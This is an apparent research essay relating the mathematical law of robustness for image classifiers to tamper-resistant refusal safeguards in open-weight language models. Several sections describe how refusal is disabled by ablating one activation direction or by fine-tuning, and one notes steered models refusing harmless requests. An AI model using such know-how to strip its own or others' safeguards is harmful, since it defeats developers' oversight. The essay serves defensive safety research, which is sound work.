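# What research on adversarially robust image classifiers implies for tamper-resistant AI safety

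## Adversarial examples, tampering and the question of dimension

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to cause a mistake. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "panda" to a picture. Tamper resistance is a newer concern, mainly for language models. It is the ability of a safeguard, such as a trained refusal to help with weapons, to survive an attacker who changes the model itself and not just its input text.

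Research on adversarially robust classifiers is more than ten years old and has produced a theorem, many controlled experiments and a long list of defenses that failed. Research on tamper resistance has a much shorter record. The classifier results may predict what it will find, but that depends a good deal on whether researchers in the two fields mean the same thing by words like "robust" and "capacity".

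### Attacks on images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a pattern too faint to see to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon. To make the pattern, they computed how the model's error responds to each pixel, then changed every pixel's value by the same tiny amount in the direction that raised the error.

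Their explanation was that neural networks behave too much like weighted sums. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors contains 150,528 numbers. If a model's score were a plain weighted sum of them, with weights of about 0.01 in size, an attacker could move the score by about 5.9 by shifting every number by 1/255 in the harmful direction. Each shift is a single step on the usual brightness scale, which is too small to see. The same shifts with random signs would typically move the score by only about 0.015, because most of them would cancel.

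A perturbation budget specifies the largest change an attacker may make and the norm used to measure it. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the common version as ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no number in the image may change by more than ε. Another common norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The two norms can rank changes differently. Changing all 150,528 numbers in an image by 1/255 gives a maximum norm of 0.004 but a Euclidean length of 1.5, while changing one number from 0 to 1 measures 1 under both norms.

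The budget has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn the whole image gray, and no classifier could then identify it. A per-pixel budget also leaves out many kinds of attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists rotations and adversarial patches among those open to a real adversary.

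Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change found within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.3 per pixel.

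Their remedy was adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs that the procedure generates afresh as the model changes. They wrote it as a contest between two optimizations:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the model's parameters, L the error and S the set of changes the budget allows. The inner step looks for the most damaging change to each image. The outer step adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the damaged images, and then the search starts again against the adjusted model. With this training, the digit network scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack reported in the paper.

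Color photographs were harder. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against a one-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack with the same perturbation budget. These 2017 figures are now only of historical interest as a level of performance, but they show that the same model can score lower when the attacker puts in more effort. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower it.

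The Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee of robustness that does not depend on anyone's skill at attacking. It is the most a function's output can change per unit change of its input; for f(x) = 3x it is 3. Suppose a classifier's score for "panda" exceeds its score for every other label by at least 2, and these score differences have a Lipschitz constant of 10. Then no change to the picture shorter than 0.2 can alter the label. But fitting the training data can require a large constant. If two training pictures lie 0.1 apart and the model must output +1 for one and −1 for the other, its Lipschitz constant is at least 20. A function with a small constant is smooth, and the main theorem about robustness and model size concerns smoothness.

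### Refusal inside a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of material so that it behaves as an assistant. To teach refusal, they often pair harmful requests with safe refusals, as *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) describes. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) mentions two other standard methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the model for the kind of answers people prefer, and direct preference optimization trains it directly on pairs of better and worse answers. These methods give the model a safeguard, a trained property that makes it withhold harmful output. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from the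 model altogether, which also counts as a safeguard here.

The model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at every layer for every token. In OLMo-2 1B, the small open model that Labunets studied, each activation has 2,048 numbers, so it is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. A direction in this space is an arrow of length one, and an activation's component along it is how far the activation extends in that direction. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (3, 4) has a component of 3 along the direction (1, 0). Direction ablation removes this component, leaving (0, 4).

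In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. They started from the difference between the model's average activation on harmful requests and its average activation on harmless ones. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with a warning that the information could be dangerous. Together, the two results suggest that the direction influences refusal, because a direction that was only correlated with refusal would produce neither effect.

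The models lost little else. With the direction removed, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 instead of 79.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 90.8 instead of 91.2 on a set of school mathematics problems. The one consistent exception was a test of truthfulness, on which the largest model of each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions, on subjects such as conspiracy theories, are close to what models refuse to discuss.

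The intervention had much less effect on the Llama-2 models when the developer's standard safety instructions began the conversation. The 7-billion-parameter version complied with 22.6% of harmful test requests with the instructions and 79.9% without them. The instructions don't protect against someone who runs the model and can leave them out, but the difference shows that refusal depended partly on something the intervention did not remove. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof, warn that it may not extend to larger or proprietary models, and acknowledge that the direction might just as easily represent "harm" or "danger" as refusal.

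Later studies have found more than one direction linked to refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering a model along any of them had much the same effect. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal, according to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. Although one direction was enough to switch refusal off in the models tested, this does not show that refusal occupies only one dimension.

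### Three places to attack

All the classifier attacks described above change the input. Someone with a copy of the model can also change its activations or its weights, the parameters learned in training.

| Place | What the attacker changes | How to measure the size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixels of an image, or the text of a prompt | For images, the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole change. For text, the number of tokens added or replaced, since no norm is standard |
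| Activations | The model's internal vectors while it runs | The length of the vector added, or the number of directions removed |
| Weights | The stored parameters, by further training or direct editing | Fine-tuning steps and computing cost, or the size and rank of the difference between old and new weights |

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering to include changes to either activations or weights, while Tamirisa and colleagues reserve the word for weights. The wider definition is more convenient here because Arditi and colleagues show that removing a direction from the activations is exactly equivalent to a particular edit to the weights. Input attacks are not cleanly separate from tampering either. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues found that a string of text that defeats refusal when added after a harmful request worked by reducing activation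 along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request. This result comes from a single string in a single model, so it only hints that attacks on inputs, activations and weights can exploit the same weakness.

In image research, the budget limits changes to an image so that a panda still looks like a panda. A person who has a model's weights faces no such limit and can alter them as much as they please, so researchers restrict tampering attacks in two other ways. The first is to limit the attacker's resources. Tamirisa and colleagues consider attackers restricted to, for example, 500 steps of fine-tuning, and they exclude anyone able to spend a large fraction of the original training cost, who could train a model without safeguards instead. The second is to require that the model remain useful. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model keeps most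 of its general ability, and in their main comparison they allow a relative loss of no more than 10% on a capability test. A tamper-resistant safeguard is thus one that takes substantial resources to remove or whose removal ruins the model. This is a weaker guarantee than a classifier's guarantee that no change within the budget will change its prediction.

The problem is pressing because developers now release capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated in May 2026 for the research institute Epoch AI that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Using a different index, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open model 93 days behind in December. Developers cannot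 recall downloaded copies, so any protection must be built into the model before release.

### Four meanings of capacity

People often say that robustness takes capacity, but "capacity" can mean at least four different quantities, so it is easy to mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

The input dimension, *d*, is how many numbers describe one input, which is 784 for a 28-by-28-pixel MNIST digit. The number of training examples, *n*, is 60,000 for MNIST. The number of parameters, *p*, is what most people mean when they call a model large. Mądry and colleagues increased *p* when they widened their networks, and concluded that robust classification needs more capacity. The rank of the signal, *r*, is how many independent directions in activation space carry a particular safeguard.

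Notation is easy to misread in work on language models. Papers on them, including Labunets, often write *d* for the length of an activation (2,048 in OLMo-2 1B), which is a property of the model and not of its input. *n* is also ambiguous, because it could mean the number of refusal examples or the far larger number of texts the model originally learned from.

A model can have a large *p* and a small *r*. The largest model that Arditi and colleagues tested has 72 billion parameters, yet removing one direction still suppressed most of its refusals. Its large capacity did not lead training to spread refusal across many directions. The law of robustness, the theorem that links smoothness to model size, relates *p* to *n* and *d* and does not involve *r*.

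Measuring *r* takes some judgment, because activations are noisy and nearly every direction carries a little of any signal. Stable rank is one way to handle this. It uses a matrix built from many harmful requests, where each row is one request's activations minus the average activations for harmless requests. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values (the squared Frobenius norm) divided by the square of the largest.

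A matrix with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of (100 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 100 = 1.03. A matrix with singular values of 5, 5, 5 and 5 has a stable rank of (25 + 25 + 25 + 25) / 25 = 4. Both have an ordinary rank of 4, which counts every nonzero singular value, however small. Stable rank is lower for the first matrix because one direction dominates it, while the second has no dominant direction.

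But the stable rank measures how concentrated the shifts in activations are across directions, not which directions affect the model's behavior. If every harmful request shifts the activations by the same large amount, that shared shift will keep the stable rank near 1 even when smaller differences between requests also affect whether the model refuses. Only an intervention, such as removing directions and observing how the model's behavior changes, can show which ones matter.

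### The claim to test

The single-direction result may explain why safeguards are so easy to remove. If refusal depends on one direction that the model hardly uses for anything else, an attacker can delete that direction and keep a capable model. If the safeguard were spread over hundreds of directions that ordinary abilities also use, deleting it should damage those abilities much more. But fine-tuning does not require the attacker to know which directions matter, so it might remove a widely spread safeguard as easily as a narrow one. A safeguard on a single direction could also be hard to remove if the model needed that direction for useful work, in which case the protection would come from the overlap with useful abilities rather than the number of dimensions.

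The claim is that a safeguard encoded in few dimensions is brittle, and that a robust one needs many dimensions and much of the model's capacity. The part about dimensions would be false if a low-rank safeguard withstood serious tampering, and the part about capacity would be false if a robust safeguard used little of it. A high-rank safeguard that fell easily would refute neither part, because the claim is that many dimensions are necessary for robustness, not that they are sufficient, but it would remove most of the practical reason for wanting the claim to be true.

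## The theorem linking robustness to the number of parameters

A theorem supports the half of the claim that concerns capacity. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a model needs many parameters to both fit noisy training data closely and be smooth.

The theorem concerns n training examples and a family of functions with p adjustable parameters, such as all the functions that a particular neural network can compute. Each example is an input of d numbers with a label between −1 and 1. With high probability over the random draw of the examples, every function f in the family that fits the labels below their noise level satisfies

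Lip(f) ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f, σ² is the noise level, ε is how far the training error falls below σ², and C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. The most important part is √(nd/p).

If smoothness is unimportant, about n parameters are enough to fit n labels, just as n unknowns are generally enough to solve n equations. But with p = n the bound is √d, so such a model must be steep somewhere when its inputs have many dimensions. For inputs of length about 1, a model counts as smooth if its Lipschitz constant is about 1. Getting the constant that low requires at least about nd parameters, which is d times as many. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that this may partly explain why practical networks are so much larger than they should be under classical theory.

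### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires noise in the labels, meaning that the input does not fully determine the label. Suppose every label is +1 or −1 and a random 10% of them are wrong. For an input whose correct label is +1, the best prediction is the average label, 0.8, and its mean squared error, 0.36, is the noise level. With plenty of data, a model can reach a training error of 0.30, which is 0.06 below the noise level, only by memorizing some of the wrong labels. Without noise the theorem would be false, because even a small family of functions might happen to contain a smooth one that gives every correct label.

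The theorem assumes that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function is close to its average on most inputs. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. The typical difference is therefore at most about L/√d. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the function that returns an input's first coordinate has Lipschitz constant 1 and ranges from −1 to 1. At a random point, its value is typically only about 0.01 away from zero. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on cubes also satisfy isoperimetry. The theorem covers mixtures of these distributions too, so the data may fall into clusters, provided there are few clusters compared with n.

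The other two assumptions are that a small change in the parameters produces only a small change in the function, and that no parameter is larger than some fixed power of n and d. Without a limit on size, one parameter could store unlimited information in its digits. Bubeck and Sellke used this trick to build a three-layer network for which the law fails, even though it has only one adjustable parameter. The network can fit at least three quarters of up to 2^d/100 randomly labeled points with a Lipschitz constant of at most order d^1.5.

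Ordinary networks meet both conditions on parameters. For a network with D layers, the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), although the dependence on depth nearly vanishes if the layers do not amplify their inputs too strongly. Image networks often use the same weight in many places, and such a weight counts as one parameter. If only s of the p weights are nonzero, s replaces p except inside a logarithm. Bubeck and Sellke therefore argue that nobody can get around the law by training a large network and then distilling it into a small one, unless the large network is exponentially large.

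### From a conjecture to the theorem

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) introduced the idea in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. They studied networks that sum the outputs of k neurons, each of which applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs. The data were random points on a sphere with coin-flip labels. They conjectured that any such network that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of √(n/k). Each neuron has about d parameters, so p is about kd and √(n/k) is about √(nd/p).

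A network needs about n/d neurons to memorize the labels, and at that size the conjecture predicts a Lipschitz constant of about √d. With n neurons, one for each training point, it predicts a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d, and Bubeck and colleagues gave a simple network that achieves this. The neuron for training point xᵢ computes 10·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Its output is 1 at xᵢ and 0 everywhere outside a small cap of the sphere around xᵢ. In high dimensions the caps of different training points almost never overlap, so multiplying each neuron's output by its training point's label and adding the results fits all the data with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10.

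They also trained networks on random data and recorded the steepest gradient they found at randomly drawn points. With n neurons, this gradient stayed roughly constant as d increased. With only 10n/d neurons, it grew roughly in proportion to √d, as the conjecture predicts.

Bubeck and colleagues could prove only special cases of the conjecture. In *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, Husain and Balle (2021) proved it for two-layer networks with bounded weights. Bubeck and Sellke then extended the law to almost any family of functions, again with bounded weights. The original conjecture did not restrict the weights. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved this unrestricted version for ReLU and similar nonlinearities, up to one logarithmic factor.

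Shmalo's proof also clarifies what "size" means in the law. A ReLU neuron puts a kink in the function, a boundary at which the slope suddenly changes. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by no more than 2L at a kink, so a smooth function can have only mild kinks, however large the weights behind them. Shmalo can therefore replace the number of neurons in the bound with the number of distinct kinks in the function. Adding a thousand copies of the same neuron would increase the parameter count but would not weaken the bound.

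### Why the bound holds

The main argument is short if the labels are coin flips and the fit has to be exact. To fit the data, a function f with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data, must equal +1 at about half of the training points and −1 at the others. By isoperimetry, f is close to its average almost everywhere. That average is a distance of 1 or more from at least one of +1 and −1, so f rarely takes that value. The probability that it does so at a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

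The training points are independent, so their probabilities multiply. To fit all n points, f must take the rare value on about half of them, and the chance of this is at most about exp(−nd/L²), again ignoring constants. With n = d = 1,000 and L = 10, this bound is exp(−10,000).

But a family contains many functions, and one of them might fit by luck. The union bound handles this: the probability that at least one of N events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. For N functions with Lipschitz constants of at most L, the chance that any of them fits is at most

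N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²)

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². A small family of functions can therefore fit random labels only if it includes steep ones.

A neural network can compute infinitely many functions, so the last step is to approximate them with a finite set. Bubeck and Sellke place a fine grid over the parameter space, so that every function in the family is very close to one on the grid. If each parameter has 1,000 grid values, the grid contains 1,000^p functions and log N is about 6.9p. The two assumptions about parameters keep the number of grid values per parameter from becoming too large. Replacing log N with p and ignoring the logarithmic factor gives p ≥ nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

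The full proof also covers approximate fits. Bubeck and Sellke show that a function whose training error is below the noise level must correlate with the noise in the labels. A smooth function chosen in advance is nearly constant on the data, and a constant has almost no correlation with noise that averages zero. The same counting argument then applies.

The proof uses the number of parameters only to count functions. It does not depend on which parameters matter most or on how a network represents anything in its hidden layers.

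### A construction that uses p/n dimensions

Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that achieves the lower bound, apart from constants and logarithms. The function is a sum of bumps, one centered at each training input, with a height equal to the label. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are at least 1 apart with high probability, so each bump can fall gradually to zero over a distance of 1 without changing the function's value at the other training inputs. The Lipschitz constant is then about 1. Storing n inputs of d numbers each, along with their labels, takes n(d + 1) parameters.

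With fewer parameters, the function can store only part of each input. Bubeck and Sellke project all the inputs onto a fixed subspace of p/n dimensions and place the bumps there. Projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √((p/n)/d), so the bumps must be narrower and therefore steeper. The Lipschitz constant rises to about √(nd/p), which matches the lower bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers for n = d = 1,000 are:

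| Parameters (p) | Input dimensions used (p/n) | Lipschitz constant, √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The first row is close to the smallest case the construction allows, because the subspace needs at least on the order of log n dimensions and log 1,000 is about 7.

Using more dimensions helps because an attacker then has to change the input more. Two random training inputs are typically about 1.4 apart. If the function depends on only 10 of the 1,000 dimensions, the distance between them in those 10 dimensions is about 0.14, and an attacker can turn one label into the other with a change of that size. If the function uses all 1,000 dimensions, the attacker has to cover the full 1.4.

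This is the closest the theory comes to tying robustness to the number of dimensions used. But these are dimensions of the input, and the connection comes from one particular construction.

The connection also depends on the labels being random. Suppose instead that the inputs form two tight clusters whose centers are 2 apart, with the label −1 in one cluster and +1 in the other. A function that measures an input's position along the line between the centers depends on a single dimension and gives nearly the right labels with a Lipschitz constant of 1. It does not violate the law, because the labels contain no noise to fit.

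### Limits of the bound

The law applies only to models that fit noise. If training stops when the error reaches the noise level, the theorem places no limit on the model's smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke note this themselves, and they cite adversarial training experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter as confirmation that stopping early works in practice. It is also unclear what value of d to use for real data, since pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke call their own comparison with trained image networks highly speculative.

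The Lipschitz constant is a worst-case measure over all possible inputs, including inputs that never occur. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) observes that a small constant guarantees robustness but very little follows from a large one. A function that is extremely steep in a tiny region where data almost never fall, and flat everywhere else, would have a large constant but be robust in practice.

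No universal law can fix this by using the average steepness instead of the maximum. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit random labels with an exponentially small average squared gradient. It can stay flat almost everywhere and rise sharply only near the training points. Dohmatob did prove trade-offs for average steepness, but only for more restricted models. For example, a linear model that memorizes noisy labels must have a gradient of at least the order of √n.

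The Barron norm, another measure of a function's smoothness, does not trade off with network size. It is roughly the total weight that a two-layer network needs to compute the function. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, constructed a network that memorizes its data with close to the fewest possible neurons and close to the smallest possible total weight. A small network can therefore be nearly optimal by this measure even though the law forces its Lipschitz constant to be large. Applying the law to another kind of robustness requires showing that the relevant measure trades off with size as the Lipschitz constant does.

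Finally, the law states only a necessary condition. A model with nd parameters is large enough to be smooth, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find a smooth solution.

### Later results

Theorists have since relaxed most of the original assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) requires only that the inputs have a length of at most 1. Its bound is √(n/p), without the factor d, because isoperimetry limits the variation of a smooth function to about L/√d, while on arbitrary data the variation can be as large as L times the diameter of the data. For n = d = 1,000, the bound requires a thousand parameters for a Lipschitz constant near 1, down from a million. Random points on a sphere still require a million. For real data, whose distribution is unknown, the requirement may be much closer to n than to nd.

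Wu and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for any number of parameters. Any function that fits the data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of n^(1/d), because with enough points in a limited space, some with different labels must lie close together. Ten billion examples in 10 dimensions give a bound of about 10, ignoring constants, while the same number in 1,000 dimensions gives about 1.02. This bound therefore matters only when the number of examples is exponential in the dimension.

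Other extensions keep the factor d. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, showed that the law holds under a weaker form of concentration than isoperimetry if an extra condition on capacity is met, and extended it to functions with several outputs. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers, which output a label instead of a number. A classifier with far fewer than nd parameters can still fit its training data, but either its scores change steeply with the input or its predictions are only weakly confident.

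*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that size is not sufficient for robustness. It studies two simplified kinds of neural network. In a random-feature model, the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. A tangent-kernel model approximates a network by a linear function of its weights near their starting values, which is accurate when training moves the weights very little. The paper measures sensitivity by multiplying the length of a new test input by the length of the gradient of the model's output with respect to that input. A model counts as robust if this quantity does not grow with the size of the problem.

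The random-feature model is not robust at any size. For most common nonlinearities, its sensitivity is at least on the order of n^(1/6) when the inputs have enough dimensions relative to the number of examples. With a million examples, that is at least about 10, ignoring constants. The tangent-kernel model does much better with an even nonlinearity, one that gives the same output for t and −t. Its sensitivity is then at most on the order of √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor, so it becomes robust at about the size the law requires.

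Bombari and colleagues tested this on artificial data and on two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the artificial data, sensitivity kept falling as they added parameters to models whose nonlinearity was the squaring function, which is even. It leveled off at a much higher value in models that used the hyperbolic tangent, which is not even. The difference was still visible on the real images. Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can therefore differ greatly in robustness. The experiments used ordinary training, so they don't show whether adversarial training would make better use of the extra parameters.

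These results concern smoothness, whereas image researchers usually measure robust accuracy on new pictures. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) made some progress on it by comparing a model's error under attack on its training data and on new data.

The argument starts with a calculation. Suppose a function has a Lipschitz constant of L and a mean squared training error of R, and an attacker can move each input by up to ρ. The attack can shift each output by at most Lρ, so the training error under attack is at most (√R + Lρ)². The error on new data cannot fall below the noise level σ², with or without an attack. Under attack, the error on new data therefore exceeds the training error by at least σ² − (√R + Lρ)². For example, if σ² = 0.36, R = 0.16, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the training error under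 attack is at most 0.25 and the gap is at least 0.11.

If L falls to 0.5 in this example, the guaranteed gap grows to about 0.16. A smooth function that has memorized noise looks robust on its training data, but that robustness does not carry over to new data. The smoothness in the law of robustness is therefore not the same as robust accuracy, even for image classifiers.

More and colleagues then derived lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. For the class of all smooth functions, the bound was of order n^(1/d), the same as Wu and colleagues found without any attack. For only those functions with a small loss under attack, the bound also depended on ρ. Neither bound contains p, the number of parameters. More and colleagues note that p appears only with an additional assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry.

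## Whether the theorem carries over to safeguards inside a model

The law of robustness concerns how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy data smoothly. Getting from there to the claim that a robust safeguard needs many dimensions takes something like these four premises:

1. A safeguard that survives tampering must be a smooth function.
2. Training a safeguard means fitting noisy data closely, so the law applies and a smooth safeguard needs many parameters.
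3. A safeguard that needs many parameters must use many directions in activation space.
4. A safeguard that uses many directions is hard to remove.

If premises 1 to 3 were true, robustness would require many dimensions, and premise 4 would make those dimensions worth having. But premise 2 holds only under conditions that refusal training may not meet, and premises 1, 3 and 4 have simple counterexamples.

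### Small changes and removed directions

Suppose activations have a component of +1 along some direction for every harmful request and −1 for every harmless one. A rule that refuses whenever this component is positive depends on a single dimension. The component has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so changing an activation by a distance of less than 1 cannot alter the decision.

In some settings, a rule that depends on a single direction is the most robust to small changes. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains why, using the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all sets that contain a given share of a Gaussian distribution, a half-space grows least when every point within a distance ε is added to it. A half-space consists of all the points on one side of a flat boundary, so it depends on only one direction. If activations were Gaussian, then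 among all rules that refuse the same share of requests, a one-direction rule would leave the fewest requests for which a small change could flip the decision. Real activations are not Gaussian, but the result shows that robustness to small changes does not always require many dimensions.

Direction ablation subtracts the whole component, so harmful requests move from +1 to 0, harmless ones move from −1 to 0, and the rule can no longer separate them. This change has a length of 1, exactly the distance to the boundary, so it is not small in the relevant sense. A wider margin does not help. If the components were +10 and −10, the rule would withstand any change shorter than 10, but ablation would make a change of exactly 10. A Lipschitz constant limits only the effect per unit of change, and the change ablation makes grows with the component it removes.

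The theorem applies even less to weight edits. An attacker who edits the weights replaces the function f with another function g, and the smoothness of f does not limit the difference between f(x) and g(x).

### Noise and the number of examples

The law applies only when the training error falls below the noise level. Refusal data probably contain some noise, because people disagree about borderline requests, but a model can learn to refuse clear cases without memorizing those disagreements. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively suggest reading the noise level more loosely, as the error that reasonably good non-robust models still make on new data. They also expect versions of the law to hold without noise, but proving them would require analyzing how training works as well as which functions a model can represent.

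Even if the law applies, the number of parameters it requires depends heavily on which training examples count. Suppose a safeguard takes a vector of 2,048 activations as input and is trained on 10,000 refusal examples. Ignoring constants, a smooth fit needs about 20 million parameters, or 2% of a billion-parameter model. If the examples that count are instead a trillion tokens of general text, the requirement is about 2 quadrillion parameters, 2,000 times as many as a trillion-parameter model has. The larger figure would apply only if the model fitted all that text below its noise level, which is unlikely when training passes over most of the text about once.

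Both figures could be smaller if the data has a low effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that MNIST digits vary in only slightly more than 10 dimensions, although each picture has 784 pixels. With the smaller figure for n, current models have far more parameters than a smooth safeguard would need. A shortage of parameters is therefore unlikely to explain why removing one direction was enough to disable refusal in the models Arditi and colleagues tested.

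### From parameters to directions

A function can use many parameters and still output its result along one direction. The smooth function that Bubeck and Sellke built from bumps has n(d + 1) parameters and outputs a single number. Suppose a network computed this function and added the result to its activations as a multiple of one direction. The function would have as many parameters as the law requires and be about as smooth as the law allows, but an attacker could delete its output by removing that direction from the activations.

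The reverse is also possible, because using many directions takes little capacity. A linear detector in a 2,048-dimensional space has 2,048 weights, so even a separate detector for each of 2,048 perpendicular directions would take only about 4.2 million weights, less than half a percent of a model with a billion parameters. The claim about dimensions and the claim about capacity therefore need separate evidence.

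### An example with eight directions

The following toy example is the author's own, not a published result. In it, a model carries its refusal signal along eight perpendicular directions, and harmless requests have a component of 0 along each.

Suppose every harmful request shifts the activation by 1 along each of eight directions. The shift is then always the same vector, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so the matrix of shifts has rank one even though the signal has components along all eight directions. Removing the direction of the average shift reduces all eight components to zero, and no later layer can recover them.

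Now suppose that harmful requests fall into eight equally common groups, and each group has a component of 1 along its own direction and 0 along the other seven. The shifts have a stable rank of 8. The average shift is 1/8 along every direction, and an attacker who removes its direction subtracts 1/8 from every component. The effect depends on how later layers combine the components, which is the readout:

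| | Component along the group's own direction | Component along each other direction | Sum of all eight | Largest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After removal | 7/8 | −1/8 | 0 | 7/8 |

The attack switches refusal off completely if the model refuses when the sum exceeds 1/2, even though each group keeps 7/8 of its signal in its own direction, but a model that refuses when the largest component exceeds 1/2 still refuses everything it refused before. Adding the eight components is the same as measuring the activation along the average direction and multiplying by √8, so the sum depends on only one dimension. A safeguard needs more than one dimension in both the encoding and the readout to withstand the removal of one direction.

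Stable rank describes only the encoding, so a high stable rank does not protect a safeguard whose readout depends on a single direction. Single-direction ablation works in chat models, but its success does not show whether the encoding, the readout or both are one-dimensional.

The example also contradicts the premise that a safeguard must be smooth to survive tampering. A rule that jumps from "comply" to "refuse" when the largest component crosses 1/2 has no finite Lipschitz constant, but it survives the removal.

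But its protection is limited. If one group accounted for half of all harmful requests and the other seven shared the rest equally, the average shift would point mostly along the common group's direction. Removing the average shift's direction would leave that group with only 1/8 of its signal, so the model would stop refusing half of all harmful requests. The other groups would keep about 98% of theirs. An attacker could also remove all eight directions, which make up only 0.4% of a 2,048-dimensional space. This would do the model little damage unless useful abilities depended on the same directions. And someone with access to the weights could edit just one number, raising the threshold from 1/2 to 2, without changing the encoding.

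### High dimension as a weakness

In some theories, more dimensions make a classifier easier to attack. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack that moved points only along their own sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

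They proved that this depends on the error rate and the dimension, not on the kind of model. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and lowering the rate to one in a million only about doubles it, to 0.21. In 50,000 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.01. The errors are farthest from typical points when they form a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. This arrangement again depends on a single direction.

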